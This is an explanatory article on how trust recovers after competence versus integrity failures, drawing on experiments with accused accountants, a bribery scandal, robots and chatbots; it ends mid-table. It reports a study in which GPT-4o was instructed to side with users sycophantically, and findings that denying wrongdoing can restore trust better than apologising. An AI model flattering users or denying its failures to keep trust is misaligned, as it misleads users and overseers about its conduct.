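# How trust in AI systems recovers or collapses after ethically contested decisions

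## What trust is and how its loss and recovery are measured

Trust repair is anything a person, company or machine does, after a failure, to make trust higher than it would otherwise be. Researchers first studied it among people, often in workplaces, and have since asked the same questions about robots, AI teammates and chatbots. Its success depends a good deal on why trust fell, because people may see the same harm as a mistake or as a wrong.

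An AI system that assigns a hospital's last intensive-care beds might deny one to a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia for either of two reasons. It might misread her lung scan and score her as less ill than she is, or it might read the scan correctly but give the bed to a 40-year-old man because it ranks younger patients ahead of older ones. If her son learns about the misread scan, he has reason to doubt the system's skill. Better image software would resolve that doubt, but it wouldn't resolve his objection if he learned about the age rule and thought it unjust.

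The misread scan is a competence failure, a harmful outcome that people blame on a lack of skill, knowledge or working equipment. If the son blames the age rule on bad principles, he sees an integrity failure, which is harm that people blame on bad principles, dishonesty or a broken commitment. Many people would defend the rule because the younger man has more years to lose. The decision is therefore ethically contested, meaning that some of those affected or watching judge it morally wrong, even if the system carried it out as intended.

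### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because one expects them to act well. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote the longer version of this definition, in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), with managers and employees in mind. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of why people do or don't use automated systems, Lee and See called it the most widely accepted definition of trust.

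Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a person compares their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and takes the risk only if the trust is greater. A patient might therefore rely on the triage system for a sprained wrist but not for a decision about an intensive care bed, even though her trust in it has not changed.

Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, leaving the autopilot on, or accepting an allocation without appealing. People often rely on what they do not trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish betrayal, and a patient may rely on an emergency ward they distrust because there is no other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can likewise rely on AI systems without trusting them when they have to use them.

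Trust also differs from predictability. Mayer and colleagues observe that a boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but employees keep their bad news to themselves. Similarly, once the hospital publishes the age rule, the son can predict what the system will decide about his mother, but he may be less willing than before to leave her case to it.

Trustworthiness means the qualities that make a system deserve trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds trustworthiness overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Researchers cannot tell from a trust score alone whether trust is too high, too low or well calibrated, or whether it is warranted, meaning that it would fall if the system stopped deserving it.

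### What people judge

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three perceived qualities. Competence, which they call ability, is the skill to do the task. It is specific to a domain, so people may trust an analyst with the figures but not with an important client. Benevolence is concern for the trusting person's interests, and integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Serious doubt about any one of these qualities can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others in general, so two relatives who hear the same facts about the bed can start from different levels of trust.

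The definition of integrity requires that someone adhere to principles and that the observer accept those principles. In a contested decision, the first condition can be met without the second. Someone who pursues profit at any cost adheres to a principle, but observers who reject it will not credit that person with integrity. If the triage system applied its age rule without exception, a relative who accepts the rule could see integrity in that consistency and the son could see none, without either being wrong about the facts.

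Lee and See proposed three matching bases for trust in machines. Performance corresponds to competence and covers what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process corresponds to integrity and covers how the automation works, meaning whether its algorithms suit the situation and the user's goals. Purpose corresponds to benevolence and covers why the designers built the automation and whether people use it as the designers intended.

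The correspondence is loose for contested decisions in particular. Mayer and colleagues count shared values towards integrity, while Lee and See put the same idea, taken from the same earlier paper, under purpose. The age rule could therefore be a fault of process (the ranking method is wrong) or of purpose (the designers wanted the wrong thing). *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) pairs benevolence with process and integrity with purpose, the reverse of Lee and See's table. The questions that participants answered are therefore a better basis for comparing studies than the names of the scales.

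### Asking people, and watching what they do

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, distinguished trusting beliefs about the other party, such as that she is honest, from trusting intentions, which are what a person is prepared to do in light of those beliefs. Much of the repair literature depends on this distinction. In their experiment, 200 business students played a manager and watched a videotaped interview with an accountant whose previous employer accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. The students rated her competence and integrity, which measured their beliefs, and said whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, which measured their intentions. Beliefs and intentions can change separately. The woman's son might still believe that the triage system reads scans very well and refuse to let it have any part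 in the decision about the bed.

Many questionnaires combine skill and morals into one score, but the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) scores them separately. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes its development. Malle and Ullman asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related words into up to six groups and then label the groups. Most people made at least four groups, and their labels fell into five families: competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. The current version has four adjectives for each family, all listed in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024). The performance scale includes "skilled" and "dependable", and the moral scale includes "principled", "sincere" and "kind". Respondents can also answer "Does Not Fit", which they do more often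 for simple robots and especially for the moral words.

Trust scales only partly distinguish between different kinds of lost trust. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle had 759 people read about a robot, rate it, and rate it again after reading that its behaviour had changed. One robot picked airport travellers for pat-downs and later began to disregard the airport's procedures. The subscales overlapped, so bad news about reliability also affected the ethical ratings. However, the ratings did separate into a performance pair (reliable and capable) and a moral pair (ethical and sincere). Whether the robot's behaviour got better or worse accounted for about 40% of the variation in the performance ratings and 17% in the moral ones. Because the moral ratings were less sensitive, a smaller drop in them is weak evidence of a smaller loss of moral trust.

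Live tests of the measure have been small. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an operator secretly controlled a 32-centimetre humanoid. After the robot's violation, moral trust fell sharply (p = 0.003), while performance trust showed no significant change (p = 0.07). Technical faults had left only 14 usable participants, too few for a p-value of 0.07 to show that performance trust held steady. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) questions whether Malle and Ullman's validation of the measure guarantees that it works in real encounters with robots, and notes that 76.5% of one validation sample described themselves as white.

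Researchers have since applied the same scales to chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half. People told they were in the right rated the model 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust. Because the instructions fixed the model's verdict before anyone described a quarrel, the higher moral trust can't have reflected better moral judgement.

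Trust can also be measured by watching what people do, but the results agree only loosely with what people report. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation in following it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found a wider gap. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when incentives were at stake. Checking the AI's claims can also indicate a lack of trust. One participant in the study of varied explanations wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," and Mayer and colleagues had already recommended counting monitoring as a sign of withheld trust.

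Behavioural measures of trust are harder to interpret when people disagree about what the right decision was. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of "appropriate reliance", which means following an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. Measuring this requires knowing which advice was correct. A radiologist can say what the misread scan showed, but the age rule has no correct answer that both sides would accept. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same observation about personal and moral advice in general. For such decisions, researchers can count how often people follow the system's advice, but they cannot say whether people were right to follow it without taking a side.

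### Why recovery needs two comparisons

Kox and colleagues describe a cycle of trust formation, violation and repair. Trust can form quickly, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people extend surprisingly high trust to strangers because they assume it is safe to do so until something shows otherwise. A violation removes that assumption. Each outcome then changes how people see the other party's competence, benevolence and integrity, and they carry the new view into the next encounter. A single measurement at the end misses these changes. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) names this as a limitation of two of his own earlier studies, which measured a warehouse robot's perceived trustworthiness only once.

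Even when trust is measured repeatedly, the calculated recovery depends on which earlier measurement is chosen as the baseline. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) followed trust in a robot that delivered materials. Average trust was 65.3 when participants had only read about the robot, 76.5 after it did the job, 57.0 after it failed and 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face. The apology restored 44% of the lost trust if the baseline is the peak, and all of it if the baseline is the first measurement.

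The other comparison is with people who saw the same failure and received no repair. The invented scores below show average trust in the triage system, out of 100, among relatives who heard one of the two stories about the bed.

| Failure | Response | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scan | Repair | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| Misread scan | None | 80 | 50 | 73 |
| Age rule | Repair | 80 | 40 | 55 |
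| Age rule | None | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The hospital would want to compare trust after a repair both with trust before the failure, which shows how much damage remains, and with trust in a group that received no repair, which shows what the repair did. After the misread scan, trust ended 5 points below its old level, but relatives were regaining trust even without the repair, which added only 2 points. After the age rule, trust ended 25 points below its old level, but relatives who received no repair were growing angrier, and the repair left trust 25 points higher than it would have been. If the hospital looked only at trust before the failure, it would conclude that the repair worked after the scan and failed after the age rule, when it helped far more after the age rule.

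Studies often lack one of them. Kim and colleagues measured trust before and just after the accusation in a separate pilot group, and every student in the main experiment saw the accountant respond in some way. They acknowledge that a group who saw no response would have been useful, and one of their results shows why. When she was accused of misfiling the return on purpose, ratings of her competence fell from 5.57 to 3.68 in the pilot but were about 5.7 in the main experiment, whichever response she gave. The pilot tape stopped right after the accusation, and Kim and colleagues suspect that viewers wondered whether they would next hear that she was incompetent. If so, much of the apparent two-point recovery came from hearing the rest of the interview.

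Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, come closer to having both comparisons. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game on a computer with a robot teammate, which halfway through declined to come when the player called it. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate. It came back to help after 30 seconds in both versions. On a ten-point question, trust among players who got the explanation went from 7.95 to 4.74 and by the end back to 7.89. Among the rest it went from 8.11 to 4.26 and then to 6.21. So the players without an explanation regained about half of what they had lost just by playing on, and the explanation was worth roughly another 1.7 points at the end. ("I'm busy" is still a reply, and a curt one, so silence might have compared differently.)

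The same players also filled in a 20-item trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores showed almost no advantage for the explanation. Scores fell by 5.79 points with the explanation and 6.35 without it. A gap of about half a point is very weak evidence of a difference between the groups, though Webb and colleagues count the result as support for explaining because only the larger fall was statistically significant.

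## Why failures of integrity damage trust differently from failures of competence

In the firefighting game that Webb and colleagues ran, players who got no explanation for the robot's absence still regained about half of their lost trust by continuing to play. Good performance after a failure can rebuild trust in someone's skill, but honest behaviour does much less to rebuild trust in someone caught cheating, because most people expect even a cheat to behave honestly most of the time.

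### What one act reveals

The psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979 that people see skill and honesty as limiting behaviour in opposite directions. As Kim and colleagues explain the idea, people assume that an unskilled person can't perform above a certain level, while a skilled person may perform well or badly depending on effort and the task. People therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill, but one failure as only weak evidence of incompetence.

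People assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, while a dishonest person may or may not cheat, depending on the reward and the chance of getting caught. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character, but one honest act as only weak evidence of good character. Kim and colleagues compare a batter with an embezzler. People still see a batter who has hit one home run as a home run hitter after he strikes out, but someone who embezzles once is still considered an embezzler after years without another theft.

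Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a sense of how large the difference could be:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the act if the person has the quality ÷ probability of the act if she lacks it)

The numbers here are invented for illustration. An employer is 90% confident that a new accountant is skilled and 90% confident that she is honest. Skilled accountants get 10% of tax returns wrong and unskilled ones get 60% wrong. Honest accountants cheat on 1% of returns and dishonest ones cheat on 30%.

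Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. An unskilled accountant is six times as likely as a skilled one to file a wrong return, so one wrong return cuts the odds that the accountant is skilled to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A dishonest accountant is thirty times as likely as an honest one to file a fraudulent return, so one fraud cuts the odds of honesty to 0.3 to 1, or 23%. Each correct return then multiplies the odds of skill by 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), but each honest return multiplies the odds of honesty by only 1.41 (99% divided by 70%).

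| | Confidence in her skill | Confidence in her honesty |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% |
| After one failure | 60% | 23% |
| After one good return | 77% | 30% |
| After three good returns | 94% | 46% |
| After ten good returns | over 99% | 91% |

The employer regains confidence in the accountant's skill after three correct returns, but needs ten honest ones to regain confidence in her honesty. This is partly because confidence in her honesty fell further. Even if the fraud had lowered it only to 60%, though, the accountant would have needed six honest returns, because dishonest accountants also file honest returns 70% of the time. Honest acts are even weaker evidence of honesty when someone is watching.

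The result depends on the rates. If dishonest accountants cheated on 60% of returns instead of 30%, one fraud would lower the employer's confidence to 13%, but five honest returns would be enough to restore it, because a clean record is stronger evidence of honesty when dishonest people cheat often. A single success can also show more than it does in this example, where the returns are easy enough that unskilled accountants get 40% of them right. On a hard return that half of skilled accountants and 2% of unskilled ones get right, one success would raise confidence in her skill from 60% to 97%. For the same reason, one honest act could restore a lot of trust if it required a sacrifice that dishonest people would almost never make.

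The misread scan in the hospital fits this account of skill fairly well. The age rule is a more extreme case than the accountant's fraud. A triage system without such a rule never ranks patients by age, so a single ranking by age shows that the system has the rule, and later decisions in which age made no difference can't disprove it.

### The accused accountant

Kim and colleagues used Reeder and Brewer's idea to resolve a conflict in earlier research. Some experiments had favoured apology. For example, victims thought better of a culprit who apologised. Other experiments had favoured denial. In one, people watched a mock debate in which one political candidate accused the other of sexual or financial misconduct, and the accused candidate won more votes by denying it than by apologising.

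Kim and colleagues reasoned that an apology both confirms guilt and signals that the person means to do better. They expected apology to work better than denial after a competence failure, because the admission would do little harm and people would believe the promise to improve. After an integrity failure, they expected denial to work better, because the admission would do great harm and people would put little faith in the promise.

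Their 2004 experiment kept the harm constant. The accountant's former employer accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains, either because she didn't know the tax code well enough or on purpose. The recruiter who raised the accusation had only hearsay to go on. The accountant then either accepted responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied responsibility, blamed office politics at her old firm and said the new one needn't worry. Each student saw one of the four combinations.

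On three of the five measures, the better reply depended on the accusation. Kim and colleagues reported the size of this interaction as a standardised coefficient, where 0 would mean that one reply had the same advantage over the other for both accusations. The coefficient was .44 for perceived integrity, .20 for willingness to hire her and .14 for how much responsibility to give her. They found no significant interaction for perceived competence or for a general questionnaire about willingness to take risks with her.

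In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same interviews and then read a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated and found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings from both experiments on seven-point scales. The "no ruling" columns come from the first experiment.

| Accusation | Reply | Integrity, no ruling | Integrity, guilty | Integrity, innocent | Hiring, no ruling | Hiring, guilty | Hiring, innocent |
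|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the tax code | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Didn't know the tax code | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

The first experiment supports denying a deliberate wrong more strongly than it supports apologising for a mistake. When the accusation was ignorance of the tax code, students held the job candidate equally responsible whether she apologised or denied it (3.04 in both cases), and they were only slightly more willing to hire her if she apologised. The apology also barely changed their view of her competence (4.56 after an apology, 4.46 after a denial). If apologies work by convincing people that she will do better work in future, that rating should have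 risen, but the apology instead raised her perceived integrity by about a point. A simpler explanation is that students saw admitting a mistake as a sign of honesty.

Perceived integrity also explained the effects on what students would do. When Kim and colleagues controlled for it, the interaction disappeared for both hiring and responsibilities.

The accusations of fraud and ignorance each initially lowered the quality they concerned by about three points. In the pilot group, whose tape stopped before the candidate could reply, the accusation of ignorance lowered her perceived competence from 5.64 to 2.68, and the accusation of fraud lowered her perceived integrity from 5.11 to 2.14. Willingness to hire her did fall further after the accusation of fraud, by 2.8 points against 2.0. These results don't quite test the Bayesian example, because the students had heard only a rumour, while the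 employer in that example knows about the cheating. The asymmetry appeared in how well she could recover. An apology for fraud left her perceived integrity at 2.73, not far above the pilot group's 2.14, while a denial brought it to 4.39.

Denial worked better than apology only if the board cleared her of deliberate misfiling. In that case, students rated her integrity at 5.30 if she had denied it and only 3.39 if she had apologised, even though they now knew that she had done nothing wrong. If the board found her guilty, the ratings were 2.72 after a denial and 2.63 after an apology. Kim and colleagues still found interactions between the accusation and the reply in the second experiment (.32 for perceived integrity, .19 for willingness to take risks, .10 for hiring and .09 for responsibilities), but these coefficients average over the guilty and innocent versions.

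They worried that this pattern rewards lying. A guilty accountant who had denied fraud looked no less honest than one who had confessed to it, so anyone who hoped to escape detection had little reason to confess. The pattern holds for most of their measures, but not for hiring, where students rated the accountant who had denied the fraud at 2.82 and the one who had confessed at 4.07.

Lying about a mistake turned a competence failure into an integrity failure. When an accountant denied ignorance of the tax code and the board then found her guilty, students rated her integrity 2.62, about the same as that of accountants guilty of deliberate fraud. The materials may have exaggerated this effect, because the board's ruling in both versions used the word "malfeasance," which suggests deliberate wrongdoing. But students who read the same ruling after hearing an apology still rated her integrity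 4.60, so the word can't explain most of the drop.

The return was equally wrong in every version, and students were slightly more willing to hire a woman who admitted to ignorance (4.56) than one who denied fraud (4.45). Persuading people that a failure was a mistake can therefore help trust as much as choosing between apology and denial. A hospital that described its age rule as a software error would gain trust if relatives believed it, but would be exposed as a liar if they later found the rule in the design documents.

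### Guilt, cause and remedy

Kim, Dirks and Cooper (2009), in *The Repair of Trust*, put findings like these into a more general model. They treat repair as a contest in which the person who has lost trust argues that the accused doesn't deserve it, and the accused argues the opposite. The two sides can disagree about three things:

- whether the accused did it;
- if so, whether the cause lay in the person or in the situation;
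- if it lay at least partly in the person, whether that person can change.

The woman's son could ask whether the triage system ranked his mother by age, whether that rule or the shortage of beds was to blame, and whether the hospital could remove the rule and keep it from coming back.

People accused of a failure commonly respond by disputing one of these points and conceding the ones before it. They may deny guilt, admit guilt but blame the situation, or apologize fully, which means admitting that the fault was personal and relying on the claim that they will change. Others find that claim easy to believe when the failure was one of skill, which training can improve, but hard to believe when it was one of character. Someone who has failed in competence can therefore admit guilt and personal fault with less risk to trust, while someone who has failed in integrity has reason to dispute them.

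In *When More Blame is Better than Less*, Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006) showed 189 students the accountant again, but this time she always apologised. In some versions she took all the blame, and in others she put some of it on outside causes. Taking all the blame repaired trust better after the competence failure, while partly blaming outside causes worked better after the integrity failure. This is slightly odd, because people are least likely to believe an excuse when the accused most needs one. Kim and colleagues suggest that guilt over an integrity failure is so damaging that even an excuse people doubt is better than none. Similarly, in a robot-navigation experiment that Webb and colleagues review, blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting to an integrity problem repaired it least.

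*Verbal or Written?* (Gao and Yan, 2022) describes an earlier study of broken promises in which an apology that accepted blame worked better than one that pointed to outside causes. A broken promise is normally an integrity failure, so the 2006 result would predict the reverse. The difference may be that an excuse helps a stranger at a job interview, whose story nobody can check, more than it helps someone whose victim knows what happened.

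Tomlinson and Mayer (2009), in *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, offer a rival scheme that uses three features of causes from the psychologist Bernard Weiner: whether the cause lies inside the person (locus), whether the person could have controlled it (controllability), and whether it will persist (stability). Locus and stability roughly match Kim, Dirks and Cooper's questions about the situation and about change, but controllability is an addition. A pharmacist might mislabel a bottle because she is having a stroke or because she skipped a check to go home early. The cause lies in her in both cases, but most people would blame her only in the second.

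*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) focuses on whether the victim sees the cause of a failure as stable. It proposes that voluntary efforts such as extensive apologies, compensation and structural change make the victim think the cause is unlikely to recur. The victim then sees the transgressor as fairer and becomes more willing to trust. On this view, an apology without visible change is weak after an integrity failure because it gives people little reason to think the cause has gone away.

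In most of this research, individuals judge alone, but people often make up their minds about a scandal by talking to each other. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012) compared the two in *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*. Groups were generally harder to win back, but like individuals, they trusted less when the accused denied a competence failure or apologized for an integrity failure. The gap between groups and individuals shrank when the reply suited the type of failure. Groups were harsher because of the arguments members heard from one another, not because of pressure to conform, which suggests that a reply has to persuade people after they discuss it as well as when they first hear it.

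### When apology does better after an ethical failure

Kim and colleagues' results seem to favour denying any accusation of bad character, but later experiments on ethical failures conflict on this point. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) provide the clearest support for denial in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. They gave 282 students at Lund University in Sweden newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on company orders. Some students read that the investigation was still under way and that the alleged recipients denied taking money. Others read about hidden-camera footage of an official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either apologised or denied everything.

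Fuoli and colleagues expected denial to work better than apology when the evidence was weak and worse when it was strong. Students rated the company's integrity higher after a denial in both cases, by 3.59 to 2.44 with weak evidence and by 3.16 to 2.43 with strong evidence (the footage). With strong evidence, the two replies led to about equal ratings of the company's ability and willingness to trust it. Denial also raised perceived benevolence by about 0.3 points relative to apology in both cases, though the overall statistical model for benevolence wasn't significant. Every integrity score was below 4, the middle of the scale, so students who read the denial still distrusted Renergi, but less than those who read the apology. Every group read a reply, so the experiment can't show whether an apology was better or worse than silence.

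Strength of evidence can explain much of the difference between this result and the second accountant experiment, in which proof of guilt wiped out the advantage of denial. On perceived integrity, denying a deliberate wrong scored 1.66 points higher than apologizing for it when the students had only hearsay about the accountant, 1.15 higher with weak evidence against Renergi, 0.73 higher with the footage, and 0.09 higher after the official ruling against the accountant. These are different people judging different cases, and the change from 1.15 to 0.73 could be chance, but we would expect this order if denial works by maintaining doubt. Students who read about the footage rated the evidence at only 4.84 out of 7 on average, so many probably still had some doubt. Fuoli and colleagues also point out that Swedes have unusually high trust in their justice system, and may have assumed that a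 guilty company wouldn't dare to lie.

Much of the evidence for apology comes from research on how companies should handle crises. Fuoli and colleagues cite six such experiments in which apology did more for a company's image than denial, and two that found no difference. Most of these experiments concerned accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people may well have seen as competence failures. Apology should also work better than denial in those cases under Kim and colleagues' account. In several of the experiments, the company was also obviously responsible, or it offered to pay the victims when it apologized. These results therefore mostly do not conflict with Kim and colleagues' account.

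Studies still disagree about whether an apology is the best reply to an ethical failure, and in 2018 Brühl, Basel and Kury offered an explanation. They gave 368 people an organisation's apology, excuse or refusal to accept responsibility after an integrity failure. The apology raised trust because people found it more credible than the other replies, but it also lowered trust because it made the organisation look more responsible. An experiment could therefore favour apology or another reply, depending on which effect was larger. If everyone already knows the organisation did it, an apology adds little to its apparent responsibility, so the apology's credibility should matter more. That fits an older experiment that Fuoli and colleagues describe, in which participants knew the accused person was guilty, and apology repaired that person's image better than denial.

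The effect of an apology or denial also depends on whether it comes with empathy. In *Denial and Empathy*, Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson (2019) asked 240 students to imagine confronting a boss whose misconduct had cost them a promotion or cost the whole department its bonuses. Neither apology nor denial was better overall. When the boss showed no empathy, students rated his integrity about half a point higher on average after an apology than after a denial. When he showed that he understood their anger, they rated it between half a point and a full point higher after a denial. Bagdasarov and colleagues conclude that apology is an inferior response to integrity failures, but their results don't support such a general claim. There is better evidence in the study that an apology left people feeling slightly worse than a denial did, at 3.67 against 3.52 on a five-point scale of negative emotion.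 Participants generally distrusted the boss, rating his integrity 2.02 out of 7 on average. Even the highest average, for an empathetic denial in the lost-promotion scenario, was only 3.00.

Experiments also differ in what they count as a denial. Renergi called the accusations groundless without giving reasons, and Fuoli and colleagues suspect that this helped because it left readers nothing specific to dispute. *Can You Put Humpty Together Again?*, a dissertation on combinations of repair tactics, found that a denial made innocence more believable only when evidence supported it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites a finding that, with robots, denial can do worse than no repair at all. The accountant's denial falls between a bare denial and one backed by evidence, because she blamed office politics, which gave students another explanation but no proof. Some of the success that Kim and colleagues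 credit to denial may be due to that explanation.

In three experiments, Gao and Yan found that a written apology restored trust better after integrity failures, while a spoken one worked better after competence failures. The first experiment used the accountant's story with 499 students in eastern China. They argue that a letter is a lasting commitment, which matters when people doubt someone's sincerity, and that speaking well in person can show ability. If they are right, experiments that compare a denial with only one form of apology may miss the form that would have worked best.

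Nearly all of these experiments measured trust once, within minutes of the reply, usually among students judging a stranger or an invented company. The little evidence about longer periods is mixed. Fuoli and colleagues cite a detailed case study of one organisation, which concluded that openness helped in the end, even though it can hurt at first. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on cooperation in which admitting fault worked better than denial after a short history of dealings but worse after a long one.

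## Whether people see integrity in a machine's decisions

The accused accountant, the bosses who cheated their staff and Renergi could all have meant to do wrong, but it is less clear that a machine can. An obvious objection to applying this research to AI is that software has no intentions, so it can't cheat or betray anyone. Its failures must come from faults in the code, the data or the sensors. If so, machines can fail only in competence, and questions of integrity concern only the people who build them.

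Kox and colleagues accept that AI agents lack intentionality and that the priorities in a robot's behaviour are really its developers'. But they still expect people to lose trust in the robot because of those priorities, since trust depends on what people perceive. If the woman's son sees the triage system as unprincipled, he will be less willing to leave a decision to it, whether or not it has a mind.

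This reply explains how trust can fall, but not whether the fall is deserved. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* includes the same distinction from the researcher behind a chatbot study, who stressed that the study measured what users perceived and didn't show that chatbots have any moral agency.

Another reply, which doesn't rely on perception, is that integrity depends on the principles someone follows, and a system can follow a principle without intending anything. The triage system ranks younger patients first and will do so again. That is reason enough for the son not to rely on it, whether or not he thinks it bears his mother ill will.

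### How much mind people see in a machine

People generally attribute some mind to AI systems, but little moral agency. Psychologists often divide perceived mind into agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as feeling pain and joy. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares ratings of 14 AI systems with those of animals, people and objects on both dimensions and on moral agency. ChatGPT's moral agency score did not differ significantly from a cat's, nor did the Roomba vacuum cleaner's from a crab's. Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems on general agency, close to a human toddler.

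People disagree more than these averages show. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) cites one finding that people rate the emotional capacity of language models about the same as a rock's, and another that a majority may see AI as having real mental states or even consciousness.

People seem willing to say that a robot acted on purpose. Frazier, McCurry and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, analysed answers from 122 people who had watched a video of a wheeled robot in a queue or a lift. The robot either behaved politely or broke a social norm by cutting into the queue or crowding another passenger. People who saw it misbehave still rated it 5.41 out of 7 for acting intentionally. It scored 1.10 points lower than the polite robot on performance trust and 1.82 points lower on moral trust, on scales from 0 to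 7. People who saw more agency in the robot also trusted it more, and Frazier and colleagues suggest that perceived agency contributed to that trust. But they pooled the two groups, and the polite robot scored higher on both agency and trust, so the robot's behaviour could explain some of the correlation.

The high scores for intention and low scores for moral agency don't necessarily conflict. Most people would agree that a cat can jump onto a table on purpose, but few would think it can break a promise.

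Questionnaires can also make people look surer about a machine's morals than they are. Cheng and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate how far a chatbot "has integrity" and "is truthful". Someone who finds the integrity question meaningless may still pick a number. A stronger test is to keep the harm the same, change only the reason for it, and see whether the ratings change.

### A sensor error or a chosen route

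Kox and colleagues ran such a test with 44 students, nearly all of them Dutch. Each student carried out two simulated military missions on a computer, scouting a forest or a deserted village for enemy troops. They followed a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. Both were animated characters, and a researcher in the next room controlled them, but students in the robot group believed the robot acted on its own.

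Early in each mission, the partner steered the student around an explosive. Later, another explosive went off a few metres ahead, which was startling but harmless. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had given the student bad advice and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger. Students rated the partner three times in each mission, on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for human and robot partners combined.

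| Partner's account | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Sensor error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Sensor error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chosen route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chosen route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chosen route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

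The error account raised all three ratings and brought benevolence and integrity almost back to where they started. In the choice account, students learned that their partner had knowingly put speed ahead of their safety. That account raised the ability rating, left integrity flat and lowered benevolence to 0.5 below its level just after the explosion.

Perceived ability ended slightly higher after the error account, in which the partner admitted to poor equipment, than after the choice account. Kox and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the choice account implies that the partner knew what it was doing. One possible reason is that some students blamed the sensor and not the partner. A student with a robot partner seemed to see the sensors as separate from the robot, writing, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect."

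The two accounts gave different causes, and only the error account included an admission of failure. Kox and colleagues think this admission may have worked as an apology, which may explain some of that account's advantage. Every student heard an account in each mission, so some of the recovery may have happened without one as the mission went on. Neither problem easily explains why perceived benevolence fell further after the choice account.

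The pattern was the same for humans and robots. Benevolence ratings ended at 3.8 for both after the error account and 2.7 for both after the choice account. This is good evidence that people respond to a robot's priorities, but weaker evidence that they respond to them exactly as they would to a person's. Each group had only 22 students, and students rated the animated soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 2.2 for the robot.

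Students liked the partner less after the choice account, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. Another experiment, *Red or Blue Door* (2024), was designed to test whether people would stop following a robot's advice. Seventy-five people searched a virtual-reality maze with a drone that misled them through either error or choice. Too few followed the drone's advice in the first place for the planned analysis.

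A deliberate choice doesn't always lower perceived integrity. In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, the robot also put something ahead of the player, but ratings of its integrity rose among players who learned that it was helping someone evacuate and fell among players who got no reason. Saving a life may be a better reason for putting the player second than saving time is.

### Robots that cheat

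Kox and colleagues complain that earlier experiments gave robots motives that make little sense for a machine, such as greed. But a greedy robot can be useful to experimenters, because it can cause exactly the same loss as a clumsy one. Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, designed a search game around this idea. A person and a robot look for targets, and both are supposed to raise the team's score:

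| Target | Team's score | Robot's own score |
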